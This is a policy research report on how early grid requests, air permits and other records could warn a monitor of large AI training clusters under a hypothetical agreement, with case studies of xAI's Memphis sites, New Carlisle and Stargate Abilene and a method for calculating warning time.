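On-site power usually comes from gas turbines or engines, and sometimes from fuel cells. Many developers apply to the utility as usual, run the site on generators until the connection is ready, and then keep the generators as backup. Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2025) note in *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* that this arrangement suits training, because big clusters break down fairly often anyway, so the developer can manage with fewer spare generators.

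Other developers plan to stay off the grid. *Bypassing the Grid*, Thomas's review of 59 American projects for the research firm Cleanview, identifies two very large campuses, in West Virginia and Utah, that will have no utility connection. Meta's El Paso data center falls in between. Its 366 MW of generators will run separately from the grid for five years, after which the local utility will probably seek approval to connect them.

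Forecasters disagree about how long on-site power will last. KPMG's *Grid at a crossroads*, a 2026 survey of 100 senior leaders, found that 92% thought on-site power was becoming a permanent part of how large customers get electricity. S&P Global reports that most analysts expect it to be an interim solution, with most sites eventually moving to the grid. Both could be right, since the practice may continue even as individual sites connect. A monitor can therefore expect a grid request from most of these sites at some point, but can't count on it arriving before training starts.

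Sometimes the utility itself supplies the temporary power. American Electric Power agreed to use up to 1 GW of fuel cells to power data centers until its transmission lines are ready, according to Latitude Media's *The rise of on-site generation to power AI*. The utility's files would then show the customer and the early start date.

### How soon on-site power can run

The table combines estimates from Pandey and colleagues, Thomas, and Rabobank's *The sprint* (2026).

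| Equipment | Wait for delivery | Installation |
|---|---|---|
| Mobile turbines and engines, rented or in stock | Weeks to months | About two weeks for one common turbine |
| Small industrial turbines | 12 to 36 months new, under 12 used | Weeks |
| Turbines derived from jet engines | 12 to 36 months | 2 to 4 weeks |
| Gas engines | 12 to 24 months | Weeks for small ones, up to 10 months for larger ones |
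| Fuel cells | About 3 months from order to operation at the fastest | Weeks, included in the 3 months |
| Large turbines and combined-cycle plants | 3 to 7 years from order to operation | 1 to 2.5 years, included in the total |

The table omits batteries because they only store electricity. A typical installation can supply power for two to four hours, far too short for a training run. Developers use batteries to smooth swings in a cluster's demand that are too sudden for generators to follow, and to temporarily supply power when a generator fails.

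Actual orders fit these ranges fairly well. Crusoe, the developer of OpenAI's Abilene site, ordered its first jet-derived turbines in December 2024 and completed a ten-turbine plant there 13 months later, in January 2026. For the West Virginia campus, 2 GW of engines were ordered in January 2026 for delivery between September 2026 and August 2027. Nebius, a cloud company, signed a fuel cell agreement in May 2026 and expected the first units to run before the end of the year.

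The backlog for large turbines is much longer. *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (Martucci, 2026) reported in July that the manufacturer was taking reservations for 2031. More than half of the July total was reservations, which are less definite than orders. By October the backlog had reached 122 GW, and GE Vernova (2026) expected at least 130 GW by the end of the year. Turbomachinery Magazine (2026) put the company's output at about 20 GW a year, rising to 30 GW in 2030, so 122 GW is about six years of production at the current rate. Jaffe (2026) gives backlogs of 69 GW for Siemens Energy and 35 GW for Mitsubishi's large turbines.

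These backlogs include orders from utilities worldwide, and they are a poor guide to how soon a data center can get smaller machines. Thomas found only one project that planned to put large turbines on site. Developers have instead bought ship engines, used turbines and converted aircraft engines. In *US Grid Constraints*, Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026) concluded that developers had got around the big manufacturers' shortages far more easily than many people had feared. A monitor that assumed that a developer without a GE turbine had to wait until 2031 could be wrong by four years.

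### How much capacity relies on on-site power

Roughly a quarter of planned US data center capacity would use on-site power. In February 2026, Cleanview's *Bypassing the Grid* counted 56 GW at 46 sites, about 30% of all planned capacity. The June edition counted about 90 GW at 59 sites, but the share fell to just over 25% because plans for other data centers had grown faster. By October the on-site total was above 115 GW, according to Newsroom America's *Data center developers plan more than 100 off-grid gas plants* (2026). BloombergNEF's count is higher, with 165 GW of its worldwide total in the United States, according to EconoTimes' *BNEF Tracks 181 GW of Proposed Gas-Fired Capacity Alongside Data Centers* (2026), which cautions that the figure is not a forecast.

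Much less is running. Thomas found about 2 GW operating at four projects in mid-2026:

- xAI's two sites near Memphis had about 1.5 GW of turbines.
- Abilene had 360 MW.
- Vantage's data center in Sterling, Virginia, had 132 MW.

The Vantage site has run entirely on its own turbines since September 2025, as Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants* describes. The local utility had told Vantage that a connection would take many years. A monitor that relied on the utility's date would have expected the site to open years later than it did.

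Newsroom America gives newer Cleanview figures of 4.9 GW operating and 15.8 GW under construction, together about 18% of the announced total. Part of the increase over earlier figures probably comes from a change in counting. Thomas (2026), in *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW*, said in October that operating capacity had nearly doubled since June and capacity under construction had roughly quadrupled, but the published totals imply that capacity under construction grew 14-fold. One of the largest plants now operating, in West Jordan, Utah, started up with almost no media attention.

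Forecasts of how much on-site generation developers will finish also vary. Rabobank cites an S&P estimate of 22 to 32 GW by 2030, enough for about a quarter of new data center capacity. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect on-site power to supply well over half of new US data centers from 2028. A monitor with no other information about an American site could start with a one-in-four chance that the site will use on-site power, and should use a higher figure for a giant training campus.

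### Reusing an existing connection

A company that takes over a site with a large connection can often use the power without a new large-load request if it stays within the existing limit. ERCOT's and SPP's large-load processes generally exempt existing sites whose load grows by less than a set threshold. A 100 MW cryptocurrency mine could therefore become a cluster of more than 75,000 H100s, before allowing for cooling, without appearing in either queue.

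How long the conversion takes depends on how much of the site the company can reuse. The building conversions described earlier took four to eight months. Cryptocurrency mines tend to take longer because many are simple sheds cooled by fans, and AI racks need liquid cooling and a steadier power supply. In June 2024 Core Scientific, a bitcoin miner, told investors that it planned to convert about 200 MW at its existing sites for CoreWeave, an AI cloud company, starting later that year and finishing in the first half of 2025. In 2025, after signing further contracts, it was aiming for 250 MW by the end of the year, about 18 months after the first contract. Galaxy, which is converting a mine in West Texas, planned to start delivering 133 MW in the first half of 2026, roughly a year after CoreWeave committed to the site. Nine to 18 months from contract to operation is a reasonable range for a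 mine.

The US Energy Information Administration has the best official estimate of cryptocurrency mining capacity. In early 2024 it put the capacity of 101 American mines at about 10.3 GW, or about 100 MW each on average. The total is twice the on-site gas capacity now operating at data centers. Not all of it can still be converted to AI use, because some mines are too small or too far from fast data links, and companies have already converted others.

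Older data centers have more capacity but are harder to assess. Rabobank puts US data center capacity at about 48 GW in 2025 and consumption at 176 TWh, an average draw of 20 GW. Part of the difference is spare capacity that owners need for reliability, and part belongs to new sites that are still filling up, but some owners could add AI chips without requesting more power. Cooling is a tighter constraint than power because it was designed for ordinary racks. There is no comparable national total for former factories.

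### The effect on warning time

Bridge power, which is on-site generation used until the grid connection is ready, makes the power date in the warning-time formula earlier but leaves the grid request in place. A monitor can still detect the site from the request and only has to replace the utility's power date with the date the generators start supplying power. If a site stays off-grid permanently or reuses an existing connection, there is no new request, so the monitor needs a different record to detect it.

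The table compares invented cases. The first row is the earlier example, in which power arrives in month 36. In the three on-site cases, the company clears land in month 6 and starts training 16 months later, as the fastest large American projects have done. In these cases, a monitor recognizes the company's air permit application in month 6. The conversion takes eight months, and the monitor recognizes a building permit in month 3.

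| Case | Grid request recognized | Training starts | Warning from grid request | Warning from other records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid power only | Month 9 | Month 36 | 27 months | 24 months, if land clearing in month 12 is seen at once |
| On-site bridge, early grid request | Month 9 | Month 22 | 13 months | 16 months |
| On-site bridge, late grid request | Month 27 | Month 22 | −5 months | 16 months |
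| Permanent on-site power | Never | Month 22 | None | 16 months |
| Converted site | Never | Month 8 | None | 5 months |

On-site power shortens the warning in these cases mainly because training no longer has to wait for power after the building is finished. The start date now depends on the building, so adding generators even faster wouldn't start training any sooner. The conversion gives a monitor even less warning because the building and the grid connection already exist.

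Even an off-grid project may leave an early trace in local records. Meta's data center in Bowling Green, Ohio, is due to get power from its own gas plant in summer 2027. About two and a half years earlier, in January 2025, Meta wrote to local policymakers that it would pay for substations and transmission lines to serve the site. Thomas points out that a large substation stands a few hundred feet away.

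### Records that remain

The lead times below are judgments from the cases in this section, nearly all of them American.

| Record | Time before operation | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Air permit application | Usually 12 months or more for a large gas plant | The applicant may be a power company |
| Equipment order | 8 to 24 months, or under a year for fuel cells | Public only if someone announces it, and it may not name the site |
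| New gas pipeline application | A year or more | The site may already have a pipeline |
| Gas transport contract on an existing pipeline | From almost nothing to several months | Often private |
| Company filing about a lease or conversion | 9 to 18 months | Private companies may not have to file |
| Building permit for a conversion | 3 to 8 months | May not mention AI |
| Change in metered demand | Weeks during testing, or months if a mine shuts down first | Only the utility can normally see it |

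Air permits are the best substitute for a grid request. Pandey and colleagues say permits can take a year or more even in Texas, where permitting is relatively quick, and Thomas found that they often list the exact turbine models and capacities. In June, developers had permits for about 32 GW of capacity they had not started building, so a monitor could have found these projects well before they began operating. But permits don't guarantee warning. The Memphis turbines began running before xAI had all its permits, and fuel cells emit so little pollution that they face a lighter permitting process. Ohio also has a 45-day approval for on-site power plants that requires no public notice or hearing, although it is separate from the air permit.

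The capacity on a permit usually overstates the size of the cluster, because an off-grid plant needs spare generators. One of Meta's Ohio plants has 306 MW of equipment to deliver 200 MW. In Shackelford County, Texas, 2.3 GW of engines will serve computers that use 1.4 GW, with much of the difference going to cooling. Dividing the permitted capacity by about 1.5 roughly estimates the load, but a monitor should use the plant's firm output if the permit lists it.

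Gas records are more useful for confirming a site than for finding it. Operators of interstate pipelines in the United States have to publish which customers have firm contracts and how much gas is scheduled at delivery points. An unfamiliar customer, or a new delivery point in a rural county, could support other evidence of a site. Operators of pipelines that run only within Texas, the state with the most planned on-site capacity, generally don't have to make these federal postings.

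For conversions of cryptocurrency mines, company filings may give the earliest notice. Many large miners are listed on American stock exchanges and have to report a major contract within days, which is how the public learned of Core Scientific's plans before work began. A monitor with treaty access could also use metered demand. A mine being rebuilt stops drawing most of its power for several months, and then demand returns as technicians test the new equipment. If the owner converts the site in stages, though, total demand may hardly change.

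### What limits these routes

Permits and fuel have delayed several of the biggest on-site projects. New Mexico blocked a gas pipeline for a 2.45 GW plant at one of OpenAI's Stargate sites, and Thomas thinks the site will probably miss its 2027 opening date. In New Jersey, Nebius struggled to get an air permit for a 400 MW plant, which it needed for seven of the nine blocks of computing capacity it owes Microsoft. Five states account for 83% of planned on-site capacity, partly because they have gas nearby. On-site power can also arrive after the building. Meta's finished tents in Ohio, for example, had to wait for their gas plants.

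These delays make individual dates unreliable, but the total has kept growing. In mid-2026 Cleanview expected 2.8 to 3.2 GW to be operating by the end of the year, and gave 5 GW as a low estimate for the end of 2027. Its latest figure, 4.9 GW, is close to that low estimate a year early, though some of the increase may come from counting differently.

Cost is a weaker limit. Rabobank estimates that on-site gas power costs $100 to $165 per MWh, against $90 to $95 from the grid. For a site drawing 100 MW all year, the difference is $4 million to $66 million. S&P Global estimates that on-site power costs $160 to $170 per MWh, at least twice what large customers usually pay. But the Carnegie Endowment estimates that a year's delay at a data center of this size costs more than $500 million, so a developer who avoids that delay can pay even the higher premium and still save a lot of money.

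Reused connections limit a cluster's size more strictly. Few cryptocurrency mines are nearly as large as Riot Platforms' 700 MW site in Rockdale, Texas, and an average one is far too small for the gigawatt campuses that the leading developers are building. A company that outgrows its connection has to ask the utility for more power or build its own plant, and either step creates a new record that a monitor can find.

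## Comparing the dates at actual AI campuses

At xAI's first Memphis cluster, public grid records appeared only two to 12 weeks before training began. At its second, they appeared five to eight months before the chips were running. Both clusters started on gas turbines. The new grid connections came four to nine months after training began at the first site and 10 to 14 months after the chips started at the second. A monitor who expected training to begin when the grid connection did would have been late both times. Two other large campuses, in New Carlisle, Indiana, and Abilene, Texas, have good construction dates but no established date for the original grid request, so their warning times are unknown.

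### The dates side by side

The expansion of the first Memphis site has its own column because xAI made a separate grid request for it. State dockets and transmission plans may well contain the dates listed as "Not established."

| | Colossus 1 | Colossus 1 expansion | Colossus 2 | New Carlisle | Stargate Abilene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid request | About March 2024, exact date unknown | By January 2025 | By May 2025, but not final | Not established | Not established |
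| First public grid record | June 11 to July 9, 2024 | By January 7, 2025 | May 5, 2025 | Not established | Not established |
| Construction start | March to May 2024 | By late 2024 | February 2025 | February 2024 | June 2024 |
| First power of any kind | By July 2024, turbines and 8 MW from the grid | By about May 2025, turbines | By October 2025, turbines | By about June 2025, source not established | By September 2025, source not established |
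| First training or other AI work | July 22 to September 2, 2024 | By about May 2025 | October 2025 to January 17, 2026 | About June 2025 | June to September 2025 |
| New grid connection live | January to May 1, 2025 | Apparently not by August 2026 | About November 29, 2026 | Not established | Not established |
| Warning from public grid records | 2 to 12 weeks | About 4 months at most | 5 to 8 months | Unknown | Unknown |
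| Land clearing to first AI work | No clearing needed | Not applicable | 8 to 11 months | About 16 months | 12 to 16 months |

The dates given for the first AI work at New Carlisle and Abilene are when chips were probably running. The first jobs may not have been large training runs.

### Colossus 1 and its expansion

xAI, which develops the Grok chatbot and has belonged to SpaceX since February 2026, put its first cluster in a former Electrolux factory that had closed in 2020. According to Forbes, the company's founder, Elon Musk, chose Memphis over seven or eight other sites after a few days of negotiation in March 2024, and construction began almost immediately. A local development official told WREG, a Memphis television station, that when the company was looking on March 3, it wanted to be running by June 1.

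Memphis Light, Gas and Water (MLGW), the city's utility, knew about the project early, but its officials had signed nondisclosure agreements (Michigan Public, 2024). The exact date of xAI's application is unknown. If the company applied in March, a monitor with treaty access to MLGW's files could have had roughly four to six months of warning.

The public had much less warning. The Greater Memphis Chamber, a business group, announced the project on June 5. *Memphis community opposition to TVA and MLGW request to provide 150 MW* (2024), a letter from a Memphis coalition of local groups that opposed the supply, cites two early grid records: a June 11 newspaper report on how the project would affect the grid, and MLGW's July 9 presentation to a city council committee. MLGW had little reason to publish anything sooner. Its general counsel, Sink (2024), told the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA)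 that the request needed no vote from the utility's board or the city council, and that federal law kept the results of the grid studies confidential.

At that point the grid could supply very little of what xAI wanted. MLGW's *Community Q&A on xAI* (2024) lists 8 MW available immediately, 50 MW by August 1 and 150 MW from a new substation in 2025. The first 8 MW would run about 6,000 H100s, not counting cooling. But by June 12 xAI had at least 16 gas turbines on site, with about 105 MW of capacity, according to Pallone (2026), a member of Congress who is investigating the company's data centers. In late July, Data Center Dynamics cited an estimate that xAI had about 32,000 chips in place, which would have drawn about 41 MW, five times the initial grid supply.

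On July 22, 2024, Musk posted that training had started (quoted in Tom's Hardware, 2024). Data Center Dynamics thought this unlikely because engineers would still have been finding and fixing faults. On September 2 Musk posted that the team had brought the cluster online in 122 days, according to Fierce Sensors' *Nvidia Spectrum-X Ethernet bolsters Colossus prowess*. The first large run therefore probably began between those two dates. If so, the public grid records gave between 13 days of warning (July 9 to July 22) and 83 days (June 11 to September 2). The chamber's press release would have given a monitor six more days of warning than the newspaper report.

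The well-known 122-day figure for Colossus 1 is ambiguous. NVIDIA says the facility and the computer were built in 122 days, and that training began 19 days after the first rack arrived. Counting back 122 days gives a start in early May if the count ends with Musk's September post, or on March 22 if it ends on July 22. The March date fits the Forbes account better. Pallone puts the start of construction in June, which is hard to reconcile with 16 turbines being on site by June 12. Depending on the start date, the first public grid record appeared between day 39 and day 109 of the build, so treating 122 days as the public warning would overestimate it by at least 39 days.

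TVA's approval came too late to give any warning. Saad (2024), in *At board meeting in Murray, TVA approves power agreement*, reported that the board approved 150 MW on November 7, 2024. West Kentucky Star's *TVA board meets in Murray* noted that the cluster was already online and using temporary turbines. If the monitor had waited for the vote, it would have learned of the cluster 66 to 108 days after it came online.

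The power didn't arrive immediately after approval, either. Mathews (2025) reported in *Fortune* on January 7 that the first 150 MW was still not online. The Greater Memphis Chamber's *Temporary Natural Gas Turbines Being Demobilized and Removed Over Next Two Months* (2025) shows that the new substation was supplying the site by May 1, so the connection came online two to six months after the vote. A few days after May 1, MLGW (2025) listed 142 MW from the new substation and 8 MW from the old one. MLGW had planned to raise the old one to 50 MW the previous August, so it isn't clear how much grid power the site used in late 2024.

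The grid connection took about 10 to 14 months from the first talks, compared with the working range of two to five years for a large American cluster. The same public records would have given six to 11 months of warning if xAI had waited for the new substation before starting to train, but using turbines to start earlier removed most of that warning.

In December 2023, a monitor could have learned that a holding company had bought an empty factory in Memphis, but not that it would probably hold an AI cluster. xAI didn't choose Memphis until March, and the chamber had shown the building to many companies. *The Factory That Changed Everything*, from the newsletter infrastructureresearch, still uses that purchase to date the first detection of Colossus 1 in public records to December 1. That would be a much longer warning, 187 days before the announcement and eight or nine months before training.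 The newsletter also dates the new substation's completion to August 2024, which contradicts MLGW's account in January 2025. Its average lead for completed Memphis projects, 93.5 days, is measured to the public announcement rather than to training. Searching land sales, company registrations and permits together is still a sensible way to build a watchlist.

The expansion followed the same order. Musk said in September 2024 that the cluster would double in size. In January 2025, MLGW's chief executive told the city council that a second request for 150 MW was under review. By May, xAI planned to keep about half of its operating turbines running to power the second phase's chips. If some of those chips were already running by then, the January meeting gave at most about four months of warning, and perhaps much less.

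MLGW expected to supply the second 150 MW by December 2025, and the substation was under construction in May 2025. But TVA didn't authorize the supply until February 2026, according to WHVO's *TVA board votes to extend operations at two major coal plants*. In August 2026 MLGW was still supplying less than 160 MW in total to xAI's two campuses in the county, so the second 150 MW had apparently not arrived. A monitor watching for the substation could have confirmed the expansion at least nine months before TVA's vote.

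### Colossus 2

xAI's second Memphis cluster shows how little a utility may know about a site that is months from opening. The company bought an existing building on Tulane Road in March 2025, according to the NAACP's *Notice of Intent to Sue for Violations of the Clean Air Act* (2026), a letter from the civil rights organization about the site's turbines. MLGW's public update of May 5 is the earliest established grid record. The utility had received an initial request for 260 MW and had discussed as much as 1.1 GW, but xAI hadn't submitted a final request, so MLGW wasn't studying one. A monitor who looked only for completed applications would have missed the site.

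A later utility notice could have been misleading. On July 22, 2025, MLGW (2025) reported that it was supplying about 0.5 MW at Tulane Road, enough for fewer than 400 H100s, and had no new contract there. In August, the utility's chief executive still expected neither MLGW nor TVA to supply much grid power (Hardiman, 2025, *TVA likely to be backup power for xAI*). Epoch AI believes that about 110,000 Nvidia GB200s were running at the site by October.

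The power came from Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state line. xAI told Mississippi's environmental regulator on July 25 that it would bring in portable turbines, and started installing them on August 1. Pallone counts 18 on site by August 29. The regulator had agreed that the turbines were exempt from permits, and neither it nor xAI made a public announcement. The NAACP obtained their emails through public records requests, so a monitor could not have relied on seeing them at the time.

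Infrastructureresearch describes a May 2025 filing with US securities regulators that might have helped. It disclosed a joint venture between xAI and Solaris, a power equipment supplier, with a $555 million equipment loan that covered the Tulane Road address. The filing would have given a monitor about as much warning as MLGW's update, and a better clue to where the power would come from.

Musk declared Colossus 2 operational on January 17, 2026, three months after Epoch AI's date. A thermal image from October 31, 2025 supports Epoch's date. It showed at least nine turbines running, with a combined capacity of roughly 183 MW based on ratings that xAI's consultant gave the regulator in September. At 72 chips and a little over 100 kW per rack, 110,000 GB200s would need more than 150 MW before cooling. The two estimates are close enough to suggest that most of those chips were working. Musk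 may have meant a later milestone, since his post described the site as the first gigawatt training cluster, though even in February 2026 the 27 turbines on site had a capacity of only about 495 MW.

Counting from May 5, the warning was about five months if the chips started in early October and a little over eight if they started on January 17. The shorter figure looks more likely. News of the property purchase, on March 7, would have added two months. By then xAI had a well-known cluster in the same city, so a monitor had good reason to suspect that a second large building was for AI.

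The formal grid records came long afterward. *SpaceX Colossus 2* (Voltgrid News, 2026) reports that TVA's board approved a load of more than 100 MW for MZX Tech, an xAI affiliate, on August 20, 2026. By June, the site already had 60 turbines that could generate about 1.4 GW. Musk announced the TVA connection on November 29 and put it at almost a gigawatt, but TVA has not given a figure. *SpacesXSI connected to the TVA grid* (The Daily Memphian) confirms the connection, and *Musk's Colossus 2 AI Data Center Now Drawing Power From TVA Grid* (The Nashville Focal, 2026) quotes a TVA post welcoming the company.

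Only 101 days separated TVA's approval from Musk's announcement. xAI was responsible for the transmission lines and transformers, and a 500-kilovolt connection is hard to build in three months, so the company probably started work before the vote. As with the expansion of Colossus 1, looking for the equipment would have given a monitor earlier warning than waiting for the approval.

### New Carlisle and Abilene

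The New Carlisle campus, which Amazon built and Anthropic uses, may have waited for a grid connection, but its first power source has not been established. Epoch AI estimates that the campus started operating in about June 2025, 16 months after crews began clearing the land. If the site had no other large power source, the first part of its grid connection must have been working by then.

In that case, Amazon's request was probably well under way before construction started. Applying the two-to-five-year working range to a June 2025 connection would put the request between mid-2020 and mid-2023. This is an extrapolation, and the Memphis connection was faster than the range allows. A monitor also might not have recognized the AI cluster as early as the request. A 2022 application from Amazon would have been good evidence of a data center, but would have given little reason to think that Anthropic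 would train models there.

The first places to look for better dates are Indiana's commission files and the regional transmission plans. Without those dates, we can't tell from New Carlisle how much warning a conventional grid connection gives. Land clearing gave about 16 months of warning, or nine if the monitor didn't recognize the site until September 2024, when construction began according to DataCenterNews.

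At Stargate Abilene, the chips could have begun useful work at any time between June 2025, when the first racks arrived, and September 30, when the first phase was live. That is 12 to 16 months after land clearing.

The source of Abilene's first power is less certain. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) lists both on-site gas and the grid. The ten-turbine plant wasn't complete until January 2026, more than three months after the first phase went live, so the first chips must have run on grid power, on turbines that started before the plant was finished, or on both. Neither the grid request nor the date of energization is established, and ERCOT's monthly totals don't help because they don't identify individual sites.

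At Abilene, the planned power also stayed much the same when part of it went to a different tenant. OpenAI had intended to expand the campus from 1.2 GW to 2.1 GW, then decided to put the additional capacity elsewhere. Microsoft took an adjacent 900 MW site with the same developer. A monitor who had recorded a 2.1 GW project for OpenAI would have misidentified the user of almost half the capacity, even though the total was correct.

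Meta's Prometheus campus in Ohio would be hard to add to this comparison even with a complete utility file. Work there began in 2022, perhaps before Meta planned a giant AI cluster. A request from around that time would appear to give a very long warning, but a monitor who read it then might have seen only an ordinary data center. For a campus like this, the useful record is probably a later request for more power.

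### Why the warnings differ

Much of the difference between the Memphis clusters and the others arises because xAI converted existing buildings, which is faster than building new ones and leaves less time for records to appear. xAI says construction at Colossus 1 took about four months, and Colossus 2 probably had chips running about eight months after crews began clearing land beside the existing building. New Carlisle and Abilene took about 16 months to get their first buildings running.

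Spare grid capacity helped xAI choose Memphis, but it had less effect on when training began. The chamber's development official told WREG that MLGW's ability to supply electricity was the deciding factor. The old substation could reach 50 MW with several new circuit breakers, for about $760,000. For the full 150 MW, MLGW's *xAi Project Quick Facts* lists $1.7 million of work on one transmission line, a new substation, TVA's approval and an agreement to cut consumption when the grid is short. The upgrades are small for a load that size, which helps explain why the connection took about a year, but xAI began training without waiting for it.

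On-site power had the largest effect on how much warning grid requests gave. At both Memphis sites, it meant that the start of training didn't depend on the utility's schedule, and it let xAI open Colossus 2 without a final request to MLGW. xAI did eventually want a large grid connection there, so the site produced the expected records, but in the wrong order.

Approval rules also determine when information about a project must be published. TVA's board votes only on loads above 100 MW, so xAI could take the first 50 MW in Memphis without a vote. That is enough for about 39,000 H100s, not counting power for cooling. In Louisiana, Entergy had to apply publicly to build gas plants for Meta's campus, so a record of the site appeared before Meta announced it. A project that needs a regulated utility to build new power plants is much harder to keep out of public records.

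If the chips at New Carlisle started on grid power, an early utility contract may have helped the site open sooner. Such a contract would also make the opening date more predictable. A monitor who knew the contract's terms could use the utility's date with some confidence, but the same method would have failed in Memphis.

### Why these campuses are an unusual sample

The table has only two measured warning times for separate sites and a rough upper limit for an expansion. All three come from one company, xAI, in one city, so they are closer to a single case than to three independent ones. xAI's engineers also reused their own methods, and its infrastructure manager described Colossus 2 as "copying and pasting" the first site, according to the NAACP.

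These are also among the fastest AI projects ever built, so their warnings are shorter than those for an ordinary data center. The table includes only working campuses, which leaves out projects still waiting for power. Of the seven US Stargate sites, only Abilene was operating in April 2026. Epoch AI expects the sites at Port Washington, Wisconsin, and Saline Township, Michigan, which will both use the grid, to be finished in late 2028. Meta's site in Bowling Green, Ohio, could also have a long warning because of the company's early letter about substations.

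Larger projects may also leave earlier traces. Voltgrid News reports that SpaceX has offered to pay for $3.6 billion of grid upgrades for a planned campus in Cochise County, Arizona. Upgrades on that scale are much harder to complete during a few months of confidentiality than a substation beside an old factory.

The Memphis sites, however, are well documented partly because residents objected to them. Local groups wrote to TVA, MLGW answered in public, and the NAACP requested the regulator's emails. A similar cluster that drew fewer objections, or was served by a private utility that disclosed less, might generate the same records with far fewer of them made public.

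None of these companies was trying to hide from an AI agreement. xAI used nondisclosure agreements for ordinary business reasons, and these kept Colossus 1 largely out of public view for about three months. Musk then announced the start of training on the day it supposedly happened. A developer with a stronger reason for secrecy could have skipped the press release and asked the utility to say nothing to the council, while still ordering the same turbines. Without an informant or a lucky photograph, someone monitoring public records might not have learned of the cluster until TVA's vote in November, after training had begun.

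## Calculating the warning time and judging whether it is enough

How a company will get power affects the warning time more than anything else, but a monitor usually has to estimate the warning time before it knows this. If the monitor recognizes a request a year after the company files it, the warning may be three years, or training may already have started. A typical warning time is therefore less useful than the share of clusters that give the monitor enough time to respond. With the invented figures used below, about 60% of clusters give at least six months of warning.

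### The calculation for one site

1. Record the detection date.
2. List every way the site could get enough power for a large run, including generators and any existing connection, and estimate the earliest date for each.
3. Estimate when the building will be ready and when the chips will be working.
4. Compare the earliest power date with the building and chip dates. The latest of the three is the earliest possible start of training.
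5. Subtract the detection date.
6. Repeat the calculation with optimistic and pessimistic dates.

The table applies this to three invented projects. Each company files its request in month 0, and the monitor recognizes each one in month 12.

| Source of first power | Training can start | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary grid connection | Month 49 | 37 months |
| Fast-track grid connection | Month 16 | 4 months |
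| On-site generators | Month 6 | −6 months |

The first case makes the fairly generous assumption that power arrives after four years and that the company needs another month to start training. If power instead arrived after three years, the central guess suggested earlier, training would start in month 37 and the warning would be 25 months.

The fast-track company has to start clearing land around the time it applies, because even the fastest large American projects on bare land have needed about 16 months. The on-site case is possible only in an existing building, as at xAI's first Memphis cluster. On bare land, training couldn't start by month 6 even with generators, and the warning would be about the same as in the fast-track case.

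### Why an average misleads

The three warnings average just under 12 months, but none of the projects gives anything close to that.

Even an average weighted by how common each case is can hide the clusters that give too little warning. Suppose half of all clusters use ordinary connections, a quarter use fast tracks and a quarter use on-site power. The on-site share matches the rough American figure for planned capacity, and the other two are guesses. The average warning is then 18 months, but half of the clusters give four months or less, which is too little for a monitor that needs six months to respond. If ordinary connections took another year, the average would rise to 24 months, but the warning from those clusters would not change.

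The median is no better here. Half the clusters have 37 months of warning and half have four or less, so moving one cluster from one half to the other can change the median by 33 months.

A monitor should instead choose the number of months it needs and calculate:

share with enough warning = clusters with at least that many months ÷ all clusters that start training

In this example, the monitor gets at least six months' warning for 50% of clusters and at least three months' for 75%. The denominator has to include clusters that the monitor never found, since it had no warning of them, but not requests that never led to a cluster. The monitor should count those requests separately as false alarms because they take up its time. It may also want to weight clusters by computing capacity, so that missing a gigawatt site counts for more than missing a small one.

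### What changes the result most

Start dates vary within each route, so suppose each one can fall up to 50% earlier or later, with every date in the range equally likely. Ordinary projects then start training between months 24.5 and 73.5, fast-track projects between months 8 and 24, and on-site projects between months 3 and 9. The table gives the share of clusters with at least six months of warning.

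| Monitor recognizes the request in | 80% ordinary, 10% fast-track, 10% on-site | 50% ordinary, 25% fast-track, 25% on-site | 25% ordinary, 25% fast-track, 50% on-site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 24 | 71% | 44% | 22% |
| Month 12 | 84% | 59% | 34% |
| Month 6 | 88% | 69% | 44% |
| Month 1 | 93% | 83% | 67% |

Over these ranges, the mix of power sources affects the share most. With recognition in month 12, changing the mix moves the share by 50 percentage points, from 84% to 34%. In the middle column, cutting the recognition delay from 24 months to one month raises the share by 39 points.

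A monitor can't choose how companies get their power, but it can shorten its own delay. Faster recognition helps most where ordinary connections are rare, tripling the share in the last column. Each month saved also tends to add more when the monitor is already quick. In the middle column, going from month 24 to month 12 adds about 1.2 points per month, and going from month 6 to month 1 adds almost 3.

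These shares are for a monitor that knows only that a request has been filed for a site. If the monitor then sees turbines there, it should use the on-site dates instead of the average mix.

### Warning left at each milestone

A monitor may first notice a project after the request stage. The milestone dates in the next table are also assumptions. For the ordinary project, the agreement date allows a year for studies and six months to sign. The year matches the length Howland reported for PJM's proposed review. The on-site dates loosely follow xAI's first Memphis cluster, where the new grid connection came after training.

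| Monitor first notices | Ordinary connection | Fast track | On-site power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | 49 months (month 0) | 16 months (month 0) | 6 months (month 0) |
| Signed agreement | 31 months (month 18) | 12 months (month 4) | −2 months (month 8) |
| Start of substation construction | 25 months (month 24) | 10 months (month 6) | −3 months (month 9) |
| Energization | 1 month (month 48) | 1 month (month 15) | −8 months (month 14) |

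For an ordinary connection, a monitor can wait for the signed agreement, which removes many false alarms, and still have two and a half years of warning. It could even wait until crews start building the substation. With on-site power, only the request comes before training. In all three cases, energization comes too late to be useful.

The table also suggests that a 12-month recognition delay is too pessimistic for some fast-track projects. By month 12, the company has signed its agreement and the substation has been under construction for six months. A monitor that can see the agreement at signing would have 12 months of warning instead of four.

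### How long a response takes

Detection is useful only if someone has time to act on it. No AI agreement of this kind is in force, so the durations below are judgments.

| Step | Quick | Slow |
|---|---|---|
| Check the site by other means | 2 weeks | 2 months |
| Ask for an explanation | 2 weeks | 2 months |
| Inspect | 1 month | 4 months |
| Decide what to do | 1 month | 4 months |
| Total | 3 months | 12 months |

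The six months used above is a middle value. For xAI's first Memphis cluster, public grid records gave at most 12 weeks of warning, slightly less than even the quick total.

To check by other means, a monitor can use satellite images, permits, interviews and records of who owns AI chips. The chip records are incomplete. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier chips to a company and could attribute the other 4.5 million only to China or to a mixed group of other owners. Even a traced chip might be at any of its owner's sites. If the monitor already did some of these checks to recognize the cluster, it shouldn't count them again as part of the response.

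Asking for an explanation can be useful even if the other side refuses to answer. Baker and colleagues point out that an agreement could treat a refusal to cooperate both as a violation and as a sign of a more serious one. The parties would then have grounds to act without first proving what the cluster was for.

Reaching political agreement on what to do is likely to take longer than doing it. Koopmanschap and Barten note that when all the chips are in a controlled facility, the operator can cut their power from a single point. Setting up that control at a newly discovered site could be much harder, particularly if the site has its own generators.

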